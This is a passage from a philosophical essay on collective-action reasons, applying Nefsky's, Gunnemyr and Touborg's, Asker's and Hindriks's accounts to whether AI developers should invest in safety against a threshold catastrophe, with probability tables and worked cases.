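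This answer works only if the rival's gift counts as a single condition. If each unit counts separately, 89 of the rival's units and the small developer's one make exactly 90, and the small unit becomes a necessary part of that set. A defender can reply that the rival was never going to give 89. But this answer is hard to reconcile with Nefsky's remarks about the power hose, where she treats the newcomer as a cause because the men drink her water. By that reasoning, a unit of safety work that goes into the common pool is also a cause. Gunnemyr rejects the test for other reasons too, including that it counts flipping a railway switch as a cause of a train's arrival even when both tracks lead to the station.

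The remaining option is to accept that the small developer has a reason to give its unit. A defender of this view could point out that if the rival invests, the unit will be among the 101 that prevent the catastrophe, and that the small developer can't know in advance that the rival won't invest. But the small developer does know that its unit will be unnecessary if the rival invests and useless if it doesn't. If the unit can still help, it is hard to see why the passer-by's quarter can't.

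The problem is harder to avoid in a variant of the three-of-five case. Suppose the other four developers will all do what an industry body recommends, and it hasn't yet decided between investing and skimping. Either all four will invest or none will, so the fifth developer has no chance of changing the outcome. Its investment is the same size and kind as theirs. If all five invest, the fifth developer belongs to several groups of three that were each just enough. Neither a more specific description nor the test for causes rules out its investment, and all of Nefsky's conditions hold.

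Someone who thinks that all five of the miners' rescuers helped may say that the fifth developer could help too. But a developer that knew about the industry body would also know that its money couldn't avert anything. If it therefore has no reason to invest, then its reason in the original case came from the possibility that exactly two of its rivals would invest, which is just its chance of changing the outcome.

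## Does making a good outcome more secure give a reason?

Suppose four of the developers in the three-of-five case skimp on safety. The fifth can't prevent the catastrophe by investing. But if it invests, only two other developers would have to choose differently for the world to be safe, instead of three. On Gunnemyr and Touborg's account, this gives the fifth developer a reason to invest. They think an act can promote a good outcome by making it more secure, even if the outcome never comes about.

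Gunnemyr developed the idea, partly with Touborg, in his doctoral thesis at Lund University. He divides the excuse "it makes no difference" into two premises. The first is that if an outcome will occur whether or not you act in a certain way, you have no reason related to that outcome to act that way. The second is that, in cases such as climate change, the outcome will occur either way. People who give the expected-value reply dispute the second premise, because a single act might change the outcome. Gunnemyr instead disputes the first, arguing that one drive in a petrol car makes a flood or drought more secure because fewer other emissions would then be needed to cause it.

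Gunnemyr also argues that anyone who accepts the excuse will find it hard to limit. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks individuals have no climate reason to give up a Sunday drive, and should enjoy it while working to make such drives illegal. Gunnemyr replies that Sweden's climate policy would most likely be the same whether or not he worked to change it, so the excuse would also remove his reason to campaign.

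### Three tests that fail

Consequentialists usually hold that an act promotes an outcome when the outcome depends on it. Gunnemyr and Touborg test this view with a case called Nuclear safety. Two engineers at a power plant independently notice a fault, and at the same moment each presses a button that shuts the reactor down safely. One press would have been enough, but if neither had pressed, there would have been a nuclear disaster. Since each engineer pressed, the shutdown didn't depend on the other's press. On this view, neither had an objective reason to press.

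Perhaps an engineer had a reason because her press would be a cause of the shutdown. If two causes can each be enough for the same effect, both engineers pass this test. But the test fails in a case called The lake. Three people keep boats on a lake, and each can paint the hull with cheap toxic paint or more expensive harmless paint. The lake's ecosystem can survive one toxic boat but not two. All three owners use the toxic paint, and the ecosystem collapses. If only one of them had used harmless paint, the other two boats would still have destroyed the ecosystem, so the harmless paint wouldn't have caused it to survive. The test therefore implies that none of the owners had a reason to use harmless paint, even though any two of them could have saved the lake by using it.

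Nefsky's account avoids both problems because it requires only that the act *could* be a cause of the good outcome. Using the harmless paint could have been a cause, since it would have helped save the lake if one other owner had used it too. Gunnemyr and Touborg think this test is too easy to pass, and illustrate this with a case called Coordination. Two game-show contestants on opposite sides of a wall must each raise a hand or keep it down at a signal. If they do the same thing, they win a million dollars each, and otherwise they win nothing. Both raise their hands and win.

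Each contestant had a reason to raise her hand and apparently none to keep it down, since keeping it down would have lost them both the prize. But the other contestant might have kept her hand down, and then keeping one's own hand down would have been part of what won the prize. By Nefsky's conditions, each contestant therefore also had an objective reason to keep her hand down. That is reasonable to say of a contestant who doesn't know what the other will do. It is much less plausible as a claim about what the facts favour, because one of the facts is that the other contestant raised her hand.

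### Measuring security

Gunnemyr and Touborg look for a requirement that is stricter than Nefsky's but easier to meet than causing the good outcome. They start from the theory of causation in Touborg's 2018 doctoral thesis, on which a cause must be connected to its effect by a genuine process and must also make the effect more secure. In their account of reasons, they keep only the security requirement. If the lake dies, no process leads from one owner's harmless paint to a thriving lake, but the paint can still bring the lake closer to surviving.

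They measure closeness by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. Two worlds are close at a given time if they are very similar at that time. If an outcome occurs, its security is the distance from the actual world to the nearest world where it doesn't. If an outcome doesn't occur, its security is negative, and gets lower as the nearest world where it does occur gets further away.

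Only some possible worlds are relevant. For example, a world where the toxic paint is harmless has no bearing on what the boat owners should do. Gunnemyr and Touborg call the set of relevant worlds the possibility horizon. It must include every combination of the choices open to the people involved at the time. As a rule of thumb, everything else in these worlds stays as it actually is.

A person has a reason to choose one available action over another if doing so would make a good outcome more secure and a worse alternative to that outcome less secure.

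In Nuclear safety, disaster happens only if neither engineer presses. Both press, so both choices would have to change for disaster to happen. If only one engineer had pressed, only that engineer's choice would have had to change. Each press therefore makes the safe shutdown more secure and the disaster less secure, which gives each engineer a reason to press. In The lake, if one owner switches to harmless paint, only one more owner would have to switch to save the ecosystem, instead of two. In Coordination, given what the other contestant actually does, each contestant wins the money if she raises her hand and loses it if she keeps it down, so she has a reason to raise it and none to keep it down.

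The condition mentions both the better and the worse outcome because some choices have more than two options. Suppose a railway switch can send a train to the station quickly or slowly, or derail it. Choosing the slow setting makes a slow arrival more secure than choosing the fast one would, and a slow arrival is better than a derailment. But there is no reason to choose slow over fast, because derailment is equally remote on both settings, though there is a reason to choose slow over derailing. Similarly, a developer may have a reason to run a token safety programme rather than none, but no reason to choose it over a serious one.

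### Does the account need a threshold?

Kagan and Barnett both tried to show that tiny contributions in Drops of Water must sometimes change how the men feel. Gunnemyr and Touborg's account requires only an important difference between two outcomes far apart on the scale, such as full relief of the men's suffering and no relief, so it doesn't depend on whether Kagan and Barnett succeeded.

Suppose 6,000 of the other altruists pour in their pints. "Full relief" is vague, but it might mean that the men get at least 9,000 pints. If the last altruist keeps her pint, 3,000 people would have to act differently for the men to get that much, and if she pours it in, only 2,999 would. "No relief" might mean that the men get at most 1,000 pints. Her pint raises the number of people who would have to hold back for that to happen from 5,000 to 5,001. The exact figures don't matter, because on any reasonable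 definition of the two phrases, her pint brings the men closer to full relief and takes them further from no relief. Gunnemyr and Touborg compare this to an aeroplane that is clearly getting closer to a cloud, even though the point at which it enters the cloud may be vague.

*Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, a paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, extends this approach to cases where there may be no fact of the matter about whether a given total is harmful, or whether one more contribution helps cause the harm. It argues that people still have a pro tanto reason to avoid acts that make the harm more secure.

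This is an advantage over the expected-value answer if some harms really have no thresholds, but it matters less for a single catastrophe.

### Security in the two industries

In the three-of-five case, the distance between two combinations of choices is the number of developers that would have to choose differently.

| Rivals that invest | If this developer skimps | If this developer invests |
|---|---|---|
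| 0 | Catastrophe, three changes from safety | Catastrophe, two changes from safety |
| 1 | Catastrophe, two changes from safety | Catastrophe, one change from safety |
| 2 | Catastrophe, one change from safety | Safety, one change from catastrophe |
| 3 | Safety, one change from catastrophe | Safety, two changes from catastrophe |
| 4 | Safety, two changes from catastrophe | Safety, three changes from catastrophe |

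Investing makes safety more secure in every row, so the developer always has an objective reason to invest. A consequentialist who knew what all four rivals would do would see a reason to invest only in the middle row.

The dominant-rival case gives the opposite result. When the rival gives nothing, one change, the rival giving its 100 units, would avert the catastrophe. When the rival gives 100 units, one change would bring the catastrophe about. Both are true whether or not the small developer gives its unit, so the small developer has no reason to give it. This agrees with the expected-value answer, and it doesn't require the special rule about how to describe the small developer's act that Nefsky's account seemed to need.

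All of this assumes that each developer's change of choice counts as one step, however large the developer is. Gunnemyr and Touborg define distance more loosely, by the similarity of whole states of the world, but they count people the same way in The lake and Drops of Water. Counting every developer equally works badly in some unequal industries. Suppose ninety small developers compete with the large rival, and each can give one unit. Together they could supply the 90 units needed without the rival's help. If nobody gives anything, the catastrophe is one change away from being averted, because the rival could avert it alone. If one small developer then gives its unit, the catastrophe is still one change away from being averted. So a small developer would have no reason to give its unit unless all 89 of the others had given theirs. This seems wrong, especially if the rival is certain to refuse.

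A better measure of distance would be how much effort each party would have to add or withdraw. If nobody contributed, the shortest distance to safety would then be 90 units from the small developers, not 100 from the rival. One small developer's unit would reduce that distance to 89, which would give it a reason to contribute. In the original dominant-rival case, with only one small developer, the distance is 100 units whether or not that developer contributes, so it still has no reason to.

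That last result depends on the rival's choice being all or nothing. If the rival could give any whole number of units, it would need to give 90 to avert the catastrophe alone, but only 89 if the small developer gave one. The small developer's unit would then shorten the distance, so the small developer would have a reason to give it even if the rival was certain never to give exactly 89. On the expected-value answer, the small developer gains a reason only if there is some chance that the rival will give exactly 89.

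Security also affects who is to blame. In his thesis, Gunnemyr argues that people are blameworthy for an outcome if and only if their poor quality of will, such as not caring enough about the outcome, was a cause of it. On Touborg's theory, something is a cause of an outcome only if it makes the outcome more secure. The small developer's skimping in the original case doesn't make the catastrophe more secure, so the developer can't be to blame for the catastrophe, however little it cares. It might still be to blame for skimping. If all five developers in the three-of-five case skimp out of indifference, each can be to blame for the catastrophe.

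### The principle of moral harmony

Gunnemyr and Touborg admit that people's intuitions waver about Nuclear safety, The lake and Drops of Water. They rely instead on the principle of moral harmony. On this principle, if everyone involved acts as they have objective reason to act, they will bring about the best outcome they could have achieved together. Its other supporters include Parfit and the philosophers Donald Regan and Felix Pinkert.

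It follows that when a group fails, at least one member had a reason to act differently. This is why all five developers had a reason to invest when all five skimped. Gunnemyr and Touborg also claim that if the best outcome occurs, and different behaviour would have led to a worse one, at least one person acted as they had reason to. In Nuclear safety, at least one engineer therefore had a reason to press, and since the two engineers are in the same position, both had one.

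When there are only two outcomes and distance is the number of changed choices, the security account always fits the principle about failure. Suppose a catastrophe occurs that some other combination of choices would have averted. Take one such combination that differs from the actual choices as little as possible. Any party that chooses differently in it could have brought safety one step closer by making that change alone, so it had a reason to. In the dominant-rival case, the only such party is the rival. This method picks out the same people as Parfit's smallest group, which excluded Fred Astaire from the murderers.

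But many philosophers reject moral harmony. Gunnemyr and Touborg think a criticism that Fred Feldman published in 1980 applies to a different version of the principle, which says that if everyone acted on the reasons they actually have, the outcome would be the best one. Suppose one contestant in Coordination raises her hand and the other doesn't. Each had a reason to switch, since switching alone would have made their choices match. But if both had switched, their choices still wouldn't have matched and they would still have won nothing.

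Gunnemyr and Touborg agree that this version is false. On their version, people must act on the reasons they have in the situation that results. If both contestants had done the opposite, each would still have had a reason to choose differently, so they wouldn't both have been acting as they had reason to. Whenever both contestants act as they have reason to, their choices match and they win.

This reply saves the principle but makes it less useful as a guide. The principle guarantees a good result once everyone's choices fit their reasons, but people trying to correct their mistakes may repeatedly fail to coordinate. The three-of-five case doesn't have this difficulty, because investing makes safety more secure whatever the other developers do.

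Moral harmony also can't show that security is a better idea than helping, because Gunnemyr and Touborg accept that a test based on what could be a cause, like Nefsky's, satisfies the principle too. Their argument against Nefsky depends on Coordination.

### Is a step towards safety worth taking if safety never comes?

The account is easier to believe when the outcome is good. The second press in Nuclear safety resembles a backup system, which engineers have good reason to install because they don't know what will fail. Gunnemyr and Touborg, however, claim that each engineer in the case has an objective reason to press, which must hold even given that the other engineer pressed. They also assume that the laws of nature are deterministic, and they note that in such a world an act raises the probability of an outcome only if the outcome depends on the act. So they can't appeal to the usual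 advantage of a backup, that it reduces the chance of disaster.

It is even harder to see what the extra security is worth when the catastrophe happens. If four developers skimp and the fifth invests, two more would have had to invest to avert the catastrophe instead of three, but it is just as bad. Progress towards a goal is usually useful partly because somebody may finish the job later, but in the three-of-five case nobody can, since each developer decides only once.

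Gunnemyr and Touborg find some support in the work of the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that friendship, virtue and respect depend partly on what would happen in other circumstances. A real friend, unlike a fair-weather friend, would stand by you if things became difficult, even if things never do. If facts like these matter in friendship, they might matter for reasons too. However, a friend's loyalty is part of their character, and having a loyal friend is valuable. If a catastrophe happens anyway, it isn't obvious that anyone is better off because more developers had tried to prevent it.

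Kagan's example of the fifth rescuer, who isn't needed and could save someone else instead, raises a related difficulty. Joining the other four would make their rescue more secure, so Gunnemyr and Touborg's account gives her a reason to join. But she also has a reason to save the other person, and surely she should do that. Gunnemyr and Touborg can agree if the reason from security is much weaker, but they set aside questions about how strong reasons are. A developer would need to answer those questions to choose between safety spending that won't avert a catastrophe and another use of the money that will certainly do good.

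Frank Hindriks, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, raises a similar problem for the Security Principle, which is based on Gunnemyr and Touborg's account. Under this principle, people have a pro tanto obligation not to make a harm more secure. He objects that this gives the wrong result when others are robustly unwilling to act as they should. He had already argued, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, that people are obliged to contribute only if they have a good enough prospect of helping to bring about the outcome.

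A defender of security could count an unwilling rival's change of mind as a bigger step than a wavering rival's, since more about the unwilling rival would have to be different. But this wouldn't remove the reason to invest. If four stubborn rivals skimp on safety, a safe outcome is far away, but the fifth developer's investment still brings it closer.

In *Securing obligations*, Gunnemyr and Touborg (2024) respond to Hindriks and argue that his Threshold Principle has counterintuitive results in cases of pre-emption and low probability. In their earlier paper, they also used The lake against the idea that the prospects must be good enough. If all three boat owners are unwilling to use the harmless paint, each has poor prospects of saving the lake, so none of them would have a reason to use it, and their own reluctance would excuse them all. This reply is powerful when the unwilling people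 include the person whose reasons are in question, but less so for a developer that is willing to invest and knows that its rivals aren't.

### Does the choice of horizon decide the answer?

Hindriks also objects that the Security Principle is too flexible. This objection has some basis, because changing the possibility horizon can reverse the verdict. If we treat one engineer's press as fixed, the reactor doesn't melt down in any relevant world. The safe shutdown is then infinitely secure whatever the other engineer does, so she has no reason to press. Likewise, if we treat the rivals' choices as fixed in the three-of-five case, we get the ordinary consequentialist answer again.

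Gunnemyr and Touborg see this as a strength because it explains why people's intuitions waver. Someone who says "the others have used toxic paint, so my choice won't matter" is using the smaller horizon, while someone who thinks about what the owners could do together is using the larger one. They argue that the larger horizon is the right one because only it satisfies the principle of moral harmony.

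So appealing to security alone can't persuade a consequentialist who thinks the rivals' choices should be held fixed. That requires an appeal to moral harmony, which can succeed without security in the three-of-five case because the five developers are in the same position. But security explains the verdict, and we can also use it to identify which developers had a reason in unequal industries, where moral harmony may imply only that somebody did.

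The horizon also needs a rule about whose behaviour to treat as open. Gunnemyr and Touborg allow that it might sometimes include different behaviour by machines, and they use this to explain Fanciullo's weaker sense that one can help when machines replace the other altruists. For people and companies, they include every option, however unlikely anyone is to take it.

That rule matters in the variant where four rivals will all follow an industry body's recommendation. Suppose the body recommends skimping, and all four skimp. Each could have ignored the recommendation, so the horizon includes combinations in which only some of them obey. The fifth developer's investment therefore reduces the number of changes needed for safety from three to two. This gives the developer a reason to invest, even though there was never any chance that its investment would affect the outcome.

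We could avoid this result by excluding from the horizon any choice that the rivals would certainly not make. But then the fifth developer would also lose its reason not to skimp when four independent rivals were certain to skimp, and each owner in The Lake would lose the reason not to use toxic paint when the other two were certain to use it. The Lake is the case that led Gunnemyr and Touborg to look beyond actual causes.

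## How much does the reason weaken as success becomes unlikely?

On Gunnemyr and Touborg's account, a developer in the three-of-five case has a reason to invest in safety even if all four rivals are certain to skimp. But the account doesn't settle whether that reason is strong enough to justify the cost. If its strength depends on the chance of success, that could mean the chance that the investment plays a part in averting a catastrophe or the chance that it decides whether the catastrophe happens. The first can be very high even when the second is very low.

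### Asker's three conditions

Asker judges Nefsky's account of helping by the standards that Nefsky uses to criticise rival theories. She finds three conditions in those criticisms:

- **Weightiness:** a solution should identify a reason that a minor gain in pleasure or convenience doesn't easily outweigh.
- **Generalizability:** it should identify a reason that weighty in all the collective impact cases that concern us.
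- **Connectedness:** it should identify a reason to do specifically the type of act that could bring about the good outcome if enough people did it.

Asker finds these conditions plausible but doesn't claim that a correct theory has to meet them. She argues that if they rule out Nefsky's rivals, they rule out helping too.

Nefsky objects that the expected-value answer doesn't always give a strong reason to act. Asker argues that reasons to help can be just as weak, because their strength depends partly on how large a contribution the act could make and how uncertain the outcome is. Suppose a shopper stops buying chicken to help close factory farms. A legislature might ban the farms first, whatever shoppers do. If falling sales close them instead, that will be partly because the producers failed to find new markets or cheaper methods. It may also take many years for enough other shoppers to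 join in. The shopper is therefore unlikely to contribute to closing the farms, and any contribution would be small.

Asker accepts that helping may provide a weighty reason in simpler cases, such as Drops of Water, where the contributions are the main cause of the outcome. She also accepts that an appeal to helping covers cases without thresholds, which the expected-value answer may not. She suggests there may be no general solution, and that different theories may explain our reasons in different cases.

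A catastrophe from AI could resemble either kind of case. Governments might prevent it by regulation, or AI systems might turn out to be easier to control than people feared, and then no developer's spending would have played much part. But a leading developer in an industry of five is much better placed than one shopper among millions, since it might supply a third of the effort that averts the catastrophe. Outside help can also make a contribution more useful. Asker notes that a policy meant to encourage individual acts makes it more likely that enough people will do them. A subsidy for safety research would be one such policy.

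Nefsky applies the connectedness condition to a theory on which anyone who adds water to the cart takes part in relieving the men. She objects that on this theory adding a drop is as good a way of taking part as adding a pint, although the men would stay thirsty if everyone added only a drop. Asker replies that Nefsky's own account has a similar difficulty. Her test is whether the men might stay thirsty because there are too few acts of adding water, and pouring in one drop is such an act. Nefsky could treat each amount as a separate type of act, but she would then have to say which amounts are large enough, and that seems to require a precise threshold. Asker thinks it would be better to say that larger contributions give stronger reasons. This solves much of the problem, but it still leaves some reason to pour in just a drop.

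The reason to contribute doesn't grow steadily with the size of the contribution either. Nye and colleagues show this by giving more coins to the third passer-by in Nefsky's Vending Machine. The other two have fifteen dollars between them, a dollar short of a fourth granola bar. One, two or three quarters therefore buy no extra bar, but four do. Similarly, a developer gains little by doubling a token safety programme if neither size has any chance of completing a useful defence.

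### Are helping reasons strong by default?

Nefsky could reply that reasons to help start out strong, and that poor odds weaken them without making them negligible. On this view, there is reason to act mainly because the act isn't superfluous. Asker answers that supporters of expected value could likewise say that any chance of making a difference gives a strong reason, and that the size of the chance is secondary.

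Nefsky might point out that a pint of water makes actual progress towards relief. But Asker thinks that an act with a chance of making a difference also makes a kind of progress, because it makes the outcome more likely to change. Both sides could then claim that their reasons are strong by default, but Asker finds this unconvincing in either case. If an act matters because of what it can do about an outcome, the reason for it should depend largely on how much it is likely to do. Anyone who thinks that the bare possibility of helping is a strong reason to act needs to explain why.

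The three-of-five case supports Asker. Suppose each rival independently has a 1% chance of investing. A developer that invests then has about a 0.000592 chance of being part of a success and about a 0.000588 chance of deciding the outcome. In more than 99% of the cases where it is part of a success, its investment also decides the outcome. It would be strange to say that the first chance gives a strong reason to invest and the second gives hardly any, when they are chances of almost the same thing.

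### Two chances that come apart

A developer that invests is part of a success if at least two of its four rivals also invest. If each rival invests independently with probability p, the chance of this is 6p²(1−p)² + 4p³(1−p) + p⁴. The first term is the chance that exactly two rivals invest, in which case this developer's investment decides the outcome. The other two terms together give the chance that at least three rivals invest, which would make the world safe without this developer's money.

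| Probability that each rival invests | Chance of being part of a success | Chance of tipping the outcome | Chance that the world is safe anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.049 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.688 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| 0.9 | 0.996 | 0.049 | 0.948 |

Apart from rounding, the chance of being part of a success is the chance of tipping the outcome plus the chance that the world would be safe without the developer's investment. When rivals are unlikely to invest, the world is hardly ever safe without the developer, so the chance of being part of a success is nearly the same as the chance of tipping the outcome. As rivals become more likely to invest, the chance of being part of a success keeps rising, but the chance of tipping the outcome rises and then falls. When each rival is 90% likely to invest, the developer is about twenty times as likely to be part of a success as to tip the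 outcome.

Suppose the developer faces three separate dangers, one for each row of the table, and can afford to help against only one. All three would be equally bad, and preventing each requires three of the five developers to invest. The developer is most likely to be part of a success if it joins the project that each rival is 90% likely to join, but this lowers the chance of that catastrophe only from about 5.2% to 0.4%. It is most likely to tip the outcome in the project that each rival is 50% likely to join, where investing lowers the chance of catastrophe from about 69% to 31%. That reduction is nearly eight times as large, so the developer should budget according to its chance of tipping the outcome.

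The chance of being part of a success may still matter when people later ask who deserves credit, but using it to guide spending favours causes that already have plenty of support. In an example from Nye and colleagues, a volunteer can work either for a good candidate for governor, who has a commanding lead and many helpers, or for a candidate in a close local race. The candidate for governor would do more good in office, but the local candidate needs the help more.

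### Reasons in proportion to expected benefits

Most of the literature asks whether the reason to contribute outweighs the contributor's own interests. Nye and colleagues think it is more important to compare one shared effort with another. They argue that any theory able to do this must meet a proportionality requirement: all else being equal, the strength of a reason to contribute must be proportional to the contribution's expected benefits. If one investment would reduce the chance of a catastrophe twice as much as another, there is twice as much reason to make it.

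The argument doesn't require everyone to accept the expected-value answer. A theory may hold that people should contribute because it is fair, virtuous or helpful, provided that these reasons strengthen or weaken with the expected benefits.

To apply the requirement to helping, they distinguish two measures of an act's contribution. The production measure is the act's share in the causes that together bring about the result, and the dependence measure is how far the result depends on the act. In an evenly balanced US presidential election, a vote for one candidate has about a 50% chance of helping that candidate to win, in Nefsky's sense, but perhaps a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result.

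The measures conflict in a case called Antidote Distribution. Two people have been poisoned, and three rescuers each have one dart of antidote. One victim needs one dart to survive and the other needs two. Two of the rescuers have just fired, one at each victim. The third rescuer's dart is all the antidote the first victim needs but only half of what the second needs, so a production measure gives the dart a larger share in saving the first victim than in saving the second. But only the second victim still needs another dart, so the third rescuer should obviously fire at the second.

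A defender of helping could reply that this shows only that making a difference matters more than helping when the two conflict. A rescuer with nobody else to save might still have some reason to fire at the first victim. That may be right, but a developer can always spend its safety budget on something else.

Nye and colleagues propose keeping the idea of helping but changing how we measure it. A vote would still have a 50% chance of helping, but only to a tiny degree, because it could so rarely have been decisive. They suspect that many people would find this a better reason to vote than the remote possibility of breaking a tie. The change may make the reason more appealing, but it can't affect how anyone should divide a budget, because the revised account ranks every contribution by its expected benefits. In the dominant-rival case, the small developer's unit of spending has no expected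 benefit, so under a theory that meets the requirement, the catastrophe it might have averted can't provide a strong reason to spend it.

### Is the reason strongest when the outcome is most in doubt?

Nefsky suggests that reasons to help are strongest when the chances of success are fifty-fifty. This works well in the three-of-five case if the rivals choose independently, because the chance of tipping the outcome is also highest then.

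It works less well when rivals' choices depend on one another. Nye and colleagues show this with a case called Strategic Organizing, in which a worker can help to unionise either the day shift or the night shift. The day shift needs three organisers. Three other day-shift workers will all come forward if a childcare bill passes, which is 50% likely, and none will otherwise. The night shift needs four organisers, and the worker has a 50% chance of persuading three colleagues to join her.

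Whichever shift she chooses, she has a 50% chance of being one of four organisers in a successful campaign. But on the day shift she never makes the difference, because three others are enough and she can't succeed alone. On the night shift, any successful campaign she joins would have failed without her. Nye and colleagues argue that, on Nefsky's account, she has no reason to prefer the night shift, though they have to infer how Nefsky would measure the size of a contribution. Fanciullo's One Mechanism resembles the day shift, since the altruist's pint has a good chance of being part of a success but no chance of making a difference.

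The reason to invest can also be very strong when there is little doubt about success. Suppose all five developers have to invest to avoid catastrophe, and each of the other four is 99% likely to do so. If the fifth invests, the world has about a 96% chance of being safe, but if it skimps, catastrophe is certain. Doubt about the outcome is therefore only a rough guide to the strength of the reason, which depends on how much the developer's own choice changes the probability of catastrophe. In these cases, that change is the developer's chance of tipping the outcome.

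### A good enough prospect

Hindriks looks for a position between two extremes. One requires almost nobody to contribute, because no single contribution prevents the harm. The other requires almost everyone who can contribute to do so, even if success is out of reach. An example from Nefsky counts against ignoring the odds completely. If everyone in her city walked down her quiet street at once, people would be crushed, but that gives her no reason to avoid walking there on an ordinary day.

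On Hindriks's view, a person has a pro tanto obligation to contribute only if the prospect of success is good enough. The act must raise the probability of the outcome by enough, the total probability must be high enough, and the person must have adequate reason to believe both. These thresholds depend on how much is at stake and how much the act demands of the person. Suppose people in a shopping mall have spent an hour looking for a child's lost teddy bear. They may reasonably stop once the chance of finding it is small, but if they were looking for the child, they would have to continue even with the same chance of success.

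In the three-of-five case, Hindriks's first condition concerns the chance that a developer's investment tips the outcome, which equals the amount the investment raises the probability of safety. His second condition concerns the chance that the developer is part of a success. In the dominant-rival case, the small developer fails the first condition however likely its rival is to invest.

The second condition is harder to defend. Investing lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 4.9 percentage points whether rivals are 90% or 10% likely to invest. When they are 10% likely, the chance falls from about 99.6% to 94.8%. If the total probability of safety had to be at least 10%, the developer would have an obligation in the first case but not the second, although investing would reduce the danger by the same amount in both. Hindriks can avoid this by setting the threshold very low for a catastrophe,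 but then the condition would exclude few cases.

He also claims that someone whose prospects fall below the threshold has no reason to contribute at all. He argues that moral norms create pro tanto obligations, and that a norm gives no reason when its conditions aren't met. This seems hasty, because a chance slightly too small to create an obligation could still count in favour of contributing, as it would if reasons weakened gradually.

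Hindriks also considers cases with more willing helpers than needed. A thousand hikers meet a severely dehydrated woman and must all act at once. Three bottles of water will probably save her, and seven will make her survival secure. He thinks all thousand should offer their water unless they have a way to select seven of them, such as numbers on their T-shirts. Developers could likewise agree on who will pay for which defence. But if each hiker is confident that hundreds of others will give, one more bottle hardly raises the woman's chance of survival, so it isn't clear that Hindriks's first condition requires everyone to offer one.

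### When everyone is unwilling

In another of Hindriks's cases, a dehydrated hiker will survive only if three others each give her their remaining water. One of them, Aiko, refuses because he believes water will only prolong her suffering, and nobody can change his mind. Hindriks concludes that the other two have no obligation to give their water. Aiko is still obligated to give his, because the others would give theirs if he did.

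This seems reasonable when one person stands in the way of a willing group, but its result is odd when more people refuse. Suppose two developers in the three-of-five case are willing to invest and three firmly refuse. Each of the three could avert the catastrophe by joining the willing pair, so each has an obligation to invest. If a fourth developer also refuses, none of the four can avert the catastrophe alone, so none has an obligation, including the three who had one before. Gunnemyr and Touborg make a related objection with three unwilling boat owners in The lake.

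Hindriks's best answer is that people may have a duty to mobilise others. He distinguishes people who are robustly unwilling, like Aiko, from people who are provisionally unwilling and might change their minds. If one of the other hikers were a doctor who knew the water would save the woman, and Aiko would listen, the doctor should tell him. This duty can apply even to people who don't yet have to contribute themselves. Developers in the three-of-five case can't influence one another, so this answer doesn't help there. But in a real industry, a company that thinks its own spending would be useless may still have to try to persuade its rivals, if it has a good enough chance of succeeding.

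The expected-value answer has a similar weakness. With the earlier loss of 10,000 and cost of 100, investing is worthwhile only if each rival's chance of investing is between about 4.3% and 95.7%. If all five developers follow this rule, count the loss to everyone, and believe that each rival is less than 4.3% likely to invest, none of them invests and their pessimism proves correct. Too much optimism does less damage, because if every developer invested with probability 95.7%, the chance of catastrophe would be only about 7 in 10,000. So it matters a lot whether a developer has good evidence for its pessimism.

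### What must a developer know before it gives up?

With these figures, a developer's own investment is worth the cost unless the developer is more than about 95.7% sure that each rival will skimp. This threshold rises with the size of the loss, reaching about 99.6% if the loss is 1,000,000 instead of 10,000.

The developer also has to allow for mistakes in its own judgment. Suppose the evidence suggests that each rival is only 1% likely to invest, but there is a 5% chance that the developer has misread the whole industry and each is 50% likely to. Its chance of tipping the outcome is then about 0.019, which gives an investment of 100 an expected benefit of about 193. To justify keeping the money, it would need to be about 97.5% confident in its pessimistic assessment. It would also need to know roughly how much safety work is enough, because if the threshold is uncertain, its investment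 might tip the outcome even if every rival skimps.

Nefsky allows that someone who doesn't know an act is useless can still have a subjective reason to do it, but Asker argues that ignorance alone can't make this reason strong. If it could, people could give themselves strong reasons by avoiding information or forming baseless beliefs about what their acts would achieve. She thinks a person needs good reason to believe that the act could help or make a difference. On this view, a developer with very little information doesn't automatically have a strong reason to invest. Looking for evidence that investing could help may weaken its reason, as it would for a customer who learned about Budolfson's buffers.

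Hindriks's third condition also means that a developer can't excuse itself by refusing to learn about a danger, or about a rival's willingness to cooperate. He thinks people can have adequate reason to believe something without being aware of it, if they would probably find it out by checking.

Asker is right that a developer shouldn't assume an untested safety method works just because nobody has shown that it doesn't. A developer that can't discover its rivals' plans still has to decide what to do, and its ignorance doesn't justify giving up. The claim that all its rivals will skimp also needs evidence. If the developer knows that three investments would be enough and has no reason to expect any particular number of rivals to invest, treating the chance of tipping the outcome as zero would be as baseless as assuming success.

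Finding out how likely rivals are to invest is useful, but it may not be worth much delay. Suppose two situations are equally likely, one in which each rival has a 50% chance of investing and one in which each has only a 1% chance. Investing without knowing which is true has an expected net benefit of about 1,778. If the developer could find out first and invested only in the 50% case, the expected net benefit would be 1,825. The information is therefore worth about 47, less than half the cost of the investment.

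## What reason is left when rivals have already settled the outcome?

In the three-of-five case, once three rivals have irrevocably skimped on safety, or irrevocably invested in it, another developer's investment can neither change the outcome nor help in Nefsky's sense. Any reason that developer still has to pay for safety, or to refrain from building something dangerous, must come from something other than its influence on whether catastrophe happens.

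### When somebody else would do the same

A person's choice can make just as little difference to something that hasn't happened yet, if somebody else will do it when that person refuses. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who is offered a job researching chemical weapons. George thinks nobody should develop them, but he knows that another scientist will take the job if he turns it down.

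Venkatesh uses George to show a limit of the expected-value answer. The case has a threshold, because the research goes ahead if anyone takes the job and stops if nobody does. But someone is certain to take it even if George refuses, so accepting doesn't make the research any more likely to go ahead. The expected difference he makes is zero, however terrible the weapons are.

If George were only 80% sure that someone would replace him, refusing would have a 20% chance of preventing the research. Venkatesh notes that other features of the case may cancel out this benefit. In Williams's version, the other scientist might pursue more dangerous research than George would. If there is an 80% chance of a replacement who would do 25% more harm, the expected harm is the same whether George accepts or refuses.

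Tradable emission permits can produce the same result. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, firms must buy permits to emit carbon dioxide, and the number of permits limits total emissions. When a household gives up some carbon-intensive products, the firms that would have supplied it need fewer permits. Other firms buy those permits and use them to emit instead, so the total doesn't change. Some environmentalists avoid this by buying permits and never using them.

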